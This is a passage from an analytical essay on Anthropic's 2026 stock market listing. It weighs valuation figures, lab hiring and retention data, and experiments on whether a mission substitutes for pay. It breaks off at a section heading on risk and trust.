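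The comparison works well for faults that hurt the buyer. A bank that uses Claude will pay to avoid leaks and errors, and some of the research that prevents them may also help control more powerful systems. But a bank gains almost nothing by paying extra to make a future model less likely to kill everyone, because it would bear only a tiny part of that harm. The founders acknowledged this in their remark about externalities. Investors can therefore reasonably believe that safety attracts customers without expecting Anthropic to avoid the dangers that worry its own researchers.

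Some customers may see Anthropic's principles as a risk. After Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology, the government stopped using it and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals court upheld that label in September. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that, whatever the courts decide, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

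### How much of the price is the vision?

By the time it filed, Anthropic had a large business to show. Huxiu took these figures from the S-1:

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 1,056% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% |

Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. It still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of what it owed the noteholders rose with its valuation. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, slightly more than the preliminary figure it gave investors in October. Quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144 per cent to about 45 per cent.

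In its amended filing of November 10, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share but did not state a valuation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) used the share counts to calculate a valuation of $916 billion to $1.02 trillion, or up to $1.24 trillion including employees' options and unvested shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, gave a higher figure but noted that some people had floated $2 trillion only weeks before. AI stocks had been falling, and the founders' vision did not change in those weeks, so expectations fell for a more ordinary reason.

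At the final price of $83, the shares, excluding options and unvested stock, were worth about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 16 times revenue at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion. That price assumes a lot of growth. As a rough calculation, if a mature Anthropic kept 30 per cent of its revenue as operating profit and paid 21 per cent tax, and investors paid 25 times the remaining profit, the company would be worth about $400 billion at its present size, a little over a third of the price. For buyers at $83 to earn 15 per cent a year over three years, Anthropic would then need annual revenue of about $280 billion, roughly Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year. At half that profit margin, it would need $560 billion.

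That forecast is very optimistic, but it is about a software company, and a buyer could accept it without believing in transformative AI. Someone who believed that AI would outdo industrialisation might find $1.1 trillion cheap. We therefore can't tell from the price how many investors share the founders' vision. Analysts also disagreed widely. On the first day of trading, the investment bank Needham set a target of $150 a share (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), which implies a value of nearly $2 trillion.

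Anthropic's valuation has fallen relative to its revenue since the spring. Private investors valued the company at $965 billion in late May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) summed up the position in June as "Quality confirmed. Price pending." The May valuation was about 51 times annualized first-quarter revenue. That exaggerates the premium, because investors could see that second-quarter revenue would be much higher. On annualized second-quarter revenue, the ratio was about 21, and by November it had fallen to 16. This fits Brown and Michael's argument that expectations matter most before there is anything to sell, although slower growth and the fall in AI stocks would also have reduced the ratio.

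Investors who bought in the sale may have taken the warning about extinction seriously. It would still have been rational to ignore it when deciding what to pay, because an investor who had bought government bonds instead would be no better off if AI killed everyone. The risk of smaller disasters does matter to the price, because shareholders would survive and could lose money through lawsuits or a government takeover.

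### Where the two share sales stand

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO on November 19, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It raised another $26 billion in a separate private sale (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The shares closed their first day just above $97, 17 per cent over the offer price, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start.

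OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that it had submitted draft paperwork by June and expected it to list in 2027. In September, Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported an interview in which Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and citing the work that safety and alignment would require. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, stressed that Altman did not blame the markets. But in June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, had reported that he was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Both reasons may be true, but only the safety reason would help him recruit safety researchers. When OpenAI does list, it will have to publish its own S-1, and its directors will be liable for how it describes AGI.

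## Hiring, pay and retention figures

If a vision attracts and keeps people, it should affect which jobs they accept and when they leave. Labour data record those decisions, and turning down money is stronger evidence that someone believes in the vision than a good answer in an interview. But labs keep their offers secret, so most public figures come from firms that reconstruct careers from online profiles.

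### Who stays for two years

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. Among people hired at least two years earlier, it found that 80 per cent had stayed for two full years at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Assuming a steady rate, about 11 per cent of Anthropic's hires left each year, compared with 18 per cent of OpenAI's. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

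SignalFire took its retention data from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs and don't always keep their profiles current. It left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new. It counted Meta as a whole because Meta's AI group has no separate LinkedIn page, so the 64 per cent figure is a poor guide to retention among Meta's AI researchers. SignalFire manages about $3 billion, invests in AI companies and uses the same database to help them recruit. Anthropic is not on its list of notable investments, but SignalFire still benefits from a striking ranking because it advertises the database.

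Journalists disagree about which employees the 80 per cent covers. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) refers to employees hired over the last two years, which can't be right, because someone hired six months ago has not had time to stay for two years. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) dates the hires to between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic was small then. It had 85 employees at the start of 2023, while OpenAI had 375 that February, according to *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha).

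The 80 per cent figure therefore probably describes about a hundred people, and if two more of them had left, it would have matched DeepMind's. The 13-point gap with OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. If people in the two groups, of about 100 and 375, were equally likely to leave, a gap that large would arise only about once in a hundred times.

The 8-to-1 ratio may partly reflect OpenAI's larger size. By the end of 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, so if everyone had been equally likely to switch, 2.6 people would have moved to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. SignalFire did not explain whether it had adjusted for size. If it had not, the preference for Anthropic after adjustment was closer to 3 to 1.

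In May 2025 SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible working, Claude's popularity among developers and the excitement around a new startup. It did not mention safety. Two months later, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) called the mission the "strongest core differentiator". SignalFire wrote this piece with Nick Lewis, who ran recruiting for Anthropic's sales side, and offered no new evidence about why people stayed.

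The piece also said that 88 per cent of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, as did 95 per cent of those offered sales jobs. Acceptance rates are more useful here because they measure how people responded to actual offers. But Lewis said Anthropic turned away even excellent candidates who did not care about its mission, so the rates cover people interviewers had already judged keen. SignalFire gave no rates for other labs. Engineers may have accepted less often than salespeople because they had better offers elsewhere.

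### Newer figures

SignalFire has not updated its retention figures for the labs. *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (SignalFire, August 2025) left the labs out of its long-term ranking because they had too little history. The firm's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), covered only the kinds of staff labs employ and concluded that the labs' organisation charts increasingly resemble those of big technology companies.

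The best recent numbers come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported the firm's findings that August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026.

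These ratios depend heavily on growth. A lab that doubles in size must hire far more people than it loses, even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. The table shows the ratio each lab would have if a tenth of its staff left every year.

| Lab | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Joiners per leaver if a tenth left each year | Joiners per leaver according to Zeki |
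|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 16 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 97% | 11 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 4 | About 2 (summer 2026) |

Growth alone would put the labs in the same order, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Zeki's ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7 people a year for every 100 it started with, and OpenAI about 21. This estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but it agrees in direction with SignalFire's retention figures.

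The two firms disagree about the size of Anthropic's lead. In August 2025, SignalFire found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each hiring between two and three engineers for each one they lost, while the other firm put Anthropic's ratio at 22. SignalFire counted a wider range of engineers over a different period, but the gap is too large for either firm's ratios to be very precise.

Zeki also found that, of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent joined Anthropic, 21 per cent Meta and 14 per cent OpenAI. Meta, which has never built its reputation on caution, attracted nearly as many of them as Anthropic did.

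### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere up to hundreds of millions of dollars to join its new superintelligence group, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI. Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself, OODA Loop reported. Because Meta approached several labs within a few months, the share of people at each lab who refused could show how well that lab retained its staff.

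Amodei would not match the offers. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dart board and hits your name", you should not earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague. He said Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, which "cannot be bought", and that some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". But Jackson names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta.

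Altman said that Meta had hired a "few great people" from OpenAI but none of the best. He told his staff that missionaries would beat mercenaries, but in the same message, which *Wired* obtained, he also argued that OpenAI's shares had much more room to rise than Meta's, and said the company was reviewing pay across its research organisation. Earlier, when Sutskever's startup tried to hire OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI reportedly countered with bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity, according to Nolan.

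OpenAI seems to have lost more people to Meta than Anthropic did. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, an automated and therefore rough tally of press reports, counts 13 researchers who joined Meta in June 2025 alone, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. We can't tell from departures how often researchers at each lab refused Meta, because nobody has published how many people Meta approached at each lab or how much it offered them. If Meta made 10 offers at Anthropic and 50 at OpenAI, two acceptances at Anthropic and ten at OpenAI would be the same acceptance rate. Meta may also have avoided approaching people it expected to refuse.

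Anthropic's case is more informative than OpenAI's because Anthropic refused to match outside offers. Those who stayed at Anthropic did so without a personal raise, while OpenAI may have paid some of its staff to stay.

Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Altman could cite these departures as support for his remark about mercenaries, but they would also be likely if researchers could get another large offer by moving again.

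### Money and mission in 2026

In July 2026, a source told Axios that Amodei was concerned about new hires coming for the money rather than the mission. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reported a reply from the engineer Gergely Orosz, who pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab. If he is right, high pay could account for much of its success in hiring.

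*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers. Most of the wealth, however, comes from equity. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported, based on the company's filings, that employees held about 1.8 billion options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average) and more than 1.1 billion shares or similar awards.

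At the listing price of $83, each option was worth about $80, and all of them together about $235 billion. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a similar total of $232 billion. The holdings were very unequal. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and 600 early employees more than $100 million. With about 5,300 people on the payroll, a typical employee probably had closer to $10 million than to the average of more than $40 million.

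Anthropic's interview question about the share price falling to zero seems to be a response to this wealth. Two former employees told Axios in August 2026 that interviewers had not always asked it (*Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*), and the earliest accounts from candidates date from 2025. The company suggests questions to its interviewers but does not fully script them, so some applicants remember a question about a stock crash and others a milder one about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Candidates also have to describe how they handled a moral quandary. It would be easier to judge whether the interview works if Anthropic published how many candidates fail it and whether those who barely pass leave sooner.

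People who moved between AI labs in 2026 had mixed motives. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder in a year to leave Thinking Machines, the startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI in June, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of that. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to found a company.

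Some researchers also told Axios that they expect their bargaining power to fall once AI can do more AI research. A researcher who thinks her skills will be worth little in five years has good reason to take the highest offer now, even if she believes in her employer's vision of AI.

### Other reasons to stay

The rising value of employees' equity is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In August 2025, while Meta was making its offers, OODA Loop put Anthropic's valuation at $170 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put it at $1.5 trillion at the listing price, a figure that only the broadest count of shares supports. An employee with $20 million of shares in August 2025 would have had about $118 million at the listing, even if new share issues had diluted her stake by a third. She could not have known this when Meta made her an offer, but if she believed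 Anthropic's forecasts, she might have turned it down for purely financial reasons.

Employees who leave early also lose their *unvested* equity, the part they have not yet earned. Suppose an engineer receives 40,000 options at $2.91 over four years and leaves after two. She gives up 20,000 options, worth $1.6 million at the listing price. Many companies give no equity to people who leave in their first year. This rule especially helps a fast-growing lab keep staff, because at Anthropic's growth rate about 60 per cent of the technical staff at year-end would have joined in the past year. A rival can compensate a recruit for the lost equity, but that becomes more expensive as the share price rises.

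DeepMind reportedly enforced *noncompete clauses*, which barred some researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months while it kept paying them. These clauses may have helped it keep staff. They could also inflate the retention figure if researchers on this enforced leave still listed DeepMind as their employer.

A company's age matters because founders hire their first employees from people they know. Anthropic's first employees came largely from the community that worries about AI risk, and the 80 per cent figure applies to that group. Its recent hires may behave differently. Denain and Hutcheson, who study job postings for the research group Epoch AI, found a sharp rise in sales-related hiring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 90 open jobs in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering.

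The loss of research freedom probably explains part of DeepMind's decline. In 2025 the lab introduced stricter reviews of papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, and its researchers increasingly had to work on Gemini. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan. This fits Besley and Ghatak's description of mission drift and suggests that a mission can keep staff until the employer abandons it. But the mission these researchers missed was open-ended science, which has little to do with making AI safe. Five current and former employees also gave more ordinary reasons for the departures, including cash from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

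People also move to work with particular colleagues. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic, and Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, has noticed that researchers who start companies bring friends with them. If Jumper joined Anthropic for its mission and the other two joined to work with him, the mission would have led to all three hires even though only Jumper cared about it.

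### Data that would separate mission from money

A lab could learn a lot from its own recruiting records if they included every offer it made, the competing offers each candidate had, and what the candidate chose. The list of researchers' alternatives that Brockman sent Musk in 2016 is a small version of such a record.

Anthropic's records would be especially useful because the company does not negotiate its offers. Similar candidates should get similar offers from Anthropic but different ones from rivals, so an analyst could see how acceptance falls as rival offers improve. Suppose 80 per cent of candidates accept Anthropic's offer when a rival offers $200,000 a year more, and half accept when the rival offers $1 million a year more. The typical candidate would then value everything besides pay at Anthropic at about $1 million a year more than at the rival.

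"Everything else" would still include colleagues, interesting work and hopes for the share price, so the analyst would also have to ask candidates what they expected the shares to be worth. The analyst could also look for sudden changes in how people saw the mission while pay stayed the same. Anthropic's dispute with the US military may have caused one. If more people accepted offers afterwards, and the increase came mainly from those with better-paid alternatives, that would be good evidence that the mission attracted them, provided the dispute had not also changed what they expected the shares to be worth.

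The stock market listing will be another test of why employees stay. Equity will do less to keep them as they earn their shares and become free to sell. If they sell and still stay when they could earn more elsewhere, it will be hard to argue that they are there mainly for the money. Departures will be harder to interpret. An employee with $50 million might leave because she only wanted the money, or because she can now fund safety research that she thinks matters more than her job.

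## Experiments and field studies of mission, pay and conduct outside AI labs

No lab has published an experiment that sent different recruiting messages to randomly chosen candidates. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments on freelancers, data-entry workers, students and village health workers. Because the messages were assigned at random, the groups that received them should otherwise be similar, which is rarely true of comparisons between labs. But these workers earned far less than AI researchers, and many of the jobs lasted minutes or days.

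### What a good cause is worth in pay

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments in online job markets. In the first, 434 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small jobs, named the lowest pay they would accept, up to 30 cents, for one minute of interpreting an image. Burbano then drew a wage at random and gave the job only to people who had asked for that much or less, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Workers who had read about the company's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11 per cent less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for. A gap that large would arise by chance about six times in a hundred.

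Nearly all the effect came from workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Those who did not see the message asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and those who saw it gave up most of that premium. This result would matter to labs if it held up, because they compete for the best people, but only about 23 of the workers who did not see the message had perfect ratings.

Burbano also asked workers how they interpreted the charity programme. Those who took it as a sign that the company treated its workers well asked for about 4 cents less than those who did not. The programme may therefore have appealed to workers' self-interest by suggesting that an unknown employer would pay them. A researcher with an offer from OpenAI does not have to worry about being paid, but she may wonder whether its leaders will keep their promises.

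In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work at a real startup. Those who read that the startup wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment bid $73 on average, while the others bid $131. This gap of $58, or 44 per cent, probably overstates the effect of the message. It was $49 after adjusting for the bidders' experience and other characteristics, and it fell to $33 when Burbano dropped the highest and lowest 2 per cent of bids.

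Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry firm and advertised in 12 American cities. They sent one of four letters to each of the 1,103 people who replied. The letters offered $11 or $15 an hour, and half of them included four extra sentences saying that some of the firm's clients were charities, which it served at cost.

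| Hourly wage | Applied after the plain letter | Applied after the letter about charities |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

On average, the four sentences raised the application rate by 8.4 percentage points and the extra $4 an hour raised it by 11, so by this measure the sentences were worth about $3 an hour. Hedblom and colleagues report a margin of error of less than half a point, which is far too small for groups of 250 to 310 people. Recalculating from the group sizes gives a probable range of 3 to 14 points for the effect of the sentences. The effect is still clearly positive, and it was about as large at the higher wage as at the lower one. But applying takes little effort, so the experiment does not show how many people would have turned down a better-paid job.

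Scientists are the closest comparison to AI researchers. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists had received, and found that employers who gave them more freedom to do science offered lower pay. He had to compare offers made to the same person because able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which hides the trade-off in comparisons between people. The same problem would affect any comparison of average pay at Anthropic and Meta.

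*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked how much extra pay they would want to take an industry job that did not let them publish. Some wanted none. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more, as did those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge rather than mainly for their careers. OpenAI's early promise of open research would therefore have appealed most to strong researchers who cared about science for its own sake, and Google DeepMind's publication limits would have put off the same people most. But freedom to publish benefits the scientist personally, so the lower pay Stern's biologists accepted for it does not show that people will give up pay for a mission to help the world.

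### Working for a cause one shares or opposes

Besley and Ghatak's motivated-agent model predicts that people who share an employer's mission need less bonus pay to work hard. In *Motivating Agents* (2013), Carpenter and Gong tested this during the 2012 US presidential election. They paid 207 students to address and stuff campaign letters for 15 minutes, and randomly assigned each student to Barack Obama's campaign or Mitt Romney's. Some students got a flat $20, and others got $20 plus either 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

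| Student's assignment | Letters with flat pay | Letters with extra pay per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred candidate | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Opposing candidate | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Overall, students working for their own side produced 72 per cent more than students working for the other side. As the model predicts, extra pay made little difference to the output of students who supported the candidate but nearly doubled the output of those who opposed him.

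The 72 per cent figure exaggerates what a lab could gain from recruiting believers, because much of the gap came from opponents who produced little or nothing. Few people who think a lab's work is wrong will apply to it, so believers are better compared with the indifferent. Students working for their own candidate produced only about a quarter more than students who did not care much about either. Among students who supported their assigned candidate, those with stronger preferences did not produce more. If that holds at labs, an interview could usefully keep out people who oppose the mission, but ranking the remaining applicants by enthusiasm would achieve little.

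### Does money attract the wrong people?

In 2010, the Zambian government had a worry similar to Amodei's about recruits who come for the money. It was turning village health work, until then often done by volunteers, into a civil-service job. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, tested this worry with two recruiting posters. In some districts the poster read "Want to serve your community?" In others it said the job would "boost your career". According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*, 1,585 people applied in 48 districts. Everyone hired received the same career information and trained together for a year, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied.

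The worry was partly justified, because the career poster attracted applicants who were more talented on average but cared less about helping others. However, the most talented applicants cared just as much about helping others under either poster, and the selection panels mostly hired the most talented. The health workers recruited with the career poster made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of underweight young children fell by 25 per cent.

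Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that talented people who could earn more elsewhere have little reason to apply for a village health job, even one with some prospect of promotion, unless they care about the work. The Zambian job started at $290 a month, and by 2019 only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for the training that led to better posts. This kind of screening, like screening by low pay, would not work at a lab that pays more than its competitors.

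Ashraf and colleagues cite two other field studies that disagree about the effect of money. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi found that higher salaries for civil-service jobs attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as public-spirited. Deserranno found that the expectation of higher earnings put off public-spirited candidates for a job with a charity that combined selling products with promoting health. That combination makes it the closer parallel to a job at a company that sells AI and promises to make it safe. Perhaps high pay changes what people think such a job is for.

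### When good works excuse bad conduct

*Moral licensing* is people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if the good deed gave them permission. People who see their AI lab as the responsible one may feel entitled to take risks they would condemn in a competitor.

To test for moral licensing, List and Momeni hired people for tedious tasks and told some of them that the company was donating to UNICEF. In their 2017 working paper, which covered more than 3,000 workers, this raised the number who shirked their main duties by 20 per cent. The published version, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, reports a 24 per cent increase among more than 1,500 workers. These are relative increases, so if 20 workers in a hundred would have shirked anyway, a 24 per cent rise means about 25 would. Chicago Booth reported that the quality of the work did not change significantly.

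Other experiments found that social responsibility improved workers' behaviour. In one that gave workers a chance to lie to their employer, a social-responsibility programme substantially reduced misreporting, by about as much as signing an honour code did. In another, List, Hedblom and Hickman hired 170 of their applicants for ten days and told them on alternate days that the day's client was a charity. On those days, workers spent about 42 per cent less paid time idle between tasks and finished each task about 24 per cent faster, with almost no loss of accuracy. We therefore can't assume that a mission makes employees behave either better or worse.

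The workers in these experiments cheated their employer, whereas a lab that cut safety testing would endanger the public. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026) is closer to that situation because it concerns company leaders and harm to outsiders. It finds that companies polluted about 14 per cent more after their chief executives won prestigious awards, and that the increase was larger when more of the executive's pay was in equity. However, the awards were not given at random, and a growing company may both win its leader an award and pollute more. The equity finding also suggests that the motive was financial gain rather than moral licensing, since the companies that polluted more also performed better financially.

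### What employers ask of people who care

A mission can also make employees easier to exploit. Burbano (2019) found in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* that a message about an employer's charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* reports three laboratory experiments in which people worked harder when their effort produced a donation to charity. Participants who played the employer and did not care about the charity took advantage of this.

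In *Understanding Contemporary Forms of Exploitation*, Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge employers who gave workers demeaning tasks or unpaid overtime. Across seven studies, participants thought this more acceptable when the worker was passionate about the job. They assumed that passionate workers would have volunteered anyway and that the work was its own reward. At an AI lab, people could use the same assumptions to justify exhausting hours, or asking a safety researcher to help with a rushed launch because she believes in the mission. Underpayment is less of a concern at a lab whose staff own millions in shares.

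In *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Bunderson and Thompson interviewed zookeepers and then surveyed 982 of them. Those who saw the work as a calling found it more meaningful and were more willing to sacrifice pay and free time for it. They also felt that their zoo had a moral duty to care for its animals properly, and they watched more closely for signs that managers were neglecting that duty. Hirschman's account of loyalty predicts both reactions. The survey can't show that a sense of calling caused these attitudes, and zookeepers who want managers to do better won't necessarily confront them.

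### Disruptive visions and investors

Van Balen, Tarakci and Sood (2019), in *Do Disruptive Visions Pay Off?*, studied whether 918 Israeli startups described a future in which they would overturn an existing market. A startup whose vision was more disruptive by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, had 22 per cent higher odds of getting funded, but raised 24 per cent less if it was funded.

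Suppose a startup with an ordinary vision has a 20 per cent chance of raising $5 million, or $1 million on average. With a more disruptive vision, its chance rises to about 23 per cent but the sum falls to $3.8 million, for an average of about $890,000. The disruptive vision makes the founders more likely to get started, but they raise slightly less on average.

One explanation is that investors like the possibility of an enormous return but limit their stake because the outcome is so uncertain. A follow-up experiment supported the idea that the possibility of an enormous return attracts investors. Or the vision may have won funding for some weaker startups that could only have raised small sums, which would lower the average even if no investor became more cautious. The study gives little support to the idea that grander promises simply bring in more money. It does not cover companies that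 can return to investors with better products each year, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

### From cents to millions

Researchers do not know how the value people place on a cause changes with their pay. Hedblom's four sentences were worth about $3 an hour, or $6,000 over a full working year. If that sum is fixed, it would be too small to matter much to someone choosing between offers that differ by $1 million. But $3 was also about 23 per cent of the average wage on offer, and if people value a cause as a share of their pay, the same share of a $2 million package would be $460,000.

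One reason to expect the larger figure is that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty, so rich employees can give more weight to other things. Another is that Burbano's best-rated workers and the most able scientists in *The Price of Silence* seemed to care more than their peers about something other than money. But a researcher earning millions, unlike a data-entry worker, can take the higher offer and give away the difference, which might pay for several safety researchers elsewhere. Taking the higher offer therefore doesn't necessarily mean she cares less about the cause.

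The experiments may overstate a single lab's advantage, because they compared an employer that mentioned a good cause with one that did not, and nearly every frontier lab mentions one. But they may understate how persuasive a lab's message can be, because reading a few sentences once is much weaker than the private talk Vendrov had with a co-founder.

None of these employers told applicants that the work might end in catastrophe, so the experiments don't show how people respond to a vision of danger. A lab could test this by copying Hedblom's design and sending interested engineers letters that stress either the dangers of AI or its benefits. It would learn little about the most sought-after researchers, because there are too few of them for a precise estimate. Even with 1,103 people, the estimated effect of Hedblom's message was uncertain by nearly six percentage points either way.

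## What lab staff believe and how company forecasts have fared

A lab that tells recruits AI will transform the world may be informing or misleading them, depending on whether its current staff believe the claim and whether its predictions come true. By late 2026 there was good evidence about how fast AI was improving, some about how fast staff expected it to improve, and very little about how dangerous they thought it was.

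### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic polled its own employees and compared their answers with those of American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of the employees who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, but only 5 per cent of American workers did.

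According to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), respondents said when they expected AI to be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Anthropic's internal poll collected 1,334 answers from all departments in four days and did not weight them.

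Depending on the question, 12 to 21 per cent of adults answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. If they had counted these adults as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the public's figure would have been between 31 and 34 per cent, so leaving them out made the gap look smaller.

About a quarter of Anthropic's staff answered, based on a payroll of about 5,300 in the autumn. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, but this could hardly explain the whole gap between staff and the public. The company-wide figure would fall to the public's level only if as few as one in five or so of the employees who didn't answer shared the expectation.

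A bigger weakness is that Anthropic surveyed its own employees and published the results ten days before filing its S-1. Employees who own shares benefit when outsiders expect rapid progress. They had little reason to lie in an internal poll, but some may have repeated the company's view without much thought. "Nobel-level" is also open to interpretation. AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024, so someone who counts discoveries made with AI's help could think this had already happened.

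The researchers also ran each person's answers through Anthropic's economic model. The median employee's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1 per cent in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4 per cent. Growth has averaged roughly 3 per cent since the Second World War. The implied rates depend heavily on the model, and nobody in either group had forecast them.

### Did they arrive with these beliefs?

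People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to a frontier lab, and Anthropic's interviewers favour candidates who care about its mission. Once hired, employees see a lot of the technology. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were running six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees also work with people who expect the same future, which worried Carlsmith before he joined.

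Sacher and colleagues think the difference comes from experience. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to reason in the same way from different starting points. But a single poll can't show whether employees held their expectations before they were hired. If 85 per cent of recruits expected a Nobel-level discovery when they accepted the job, selection would explain 46 points of the 52-point gap between staff and the public, but only 6 points if 45 per cent did.

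Anthropic could find out by asking recruits on the day they accept and again a year later. Comparing newcomers with long-serving staff would not be enough, because sceptics may have left and the company hired different kinds of people in 2022 and 2026. Questioning engineers at other companies that use Claude heavily would also help, because they have similar skills and see the same technology but don't work for a lab with a vision.

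If working at a lab does change people's minds, they aren't necessarily being misled, because they may see evidence of what AI can do, such as a model finishing a week's work in an afternoon. But employees who adopt a predicted date for transformative AI because everyone around them believes it have learned only about their colleagues' opinions.

### Risk and trust

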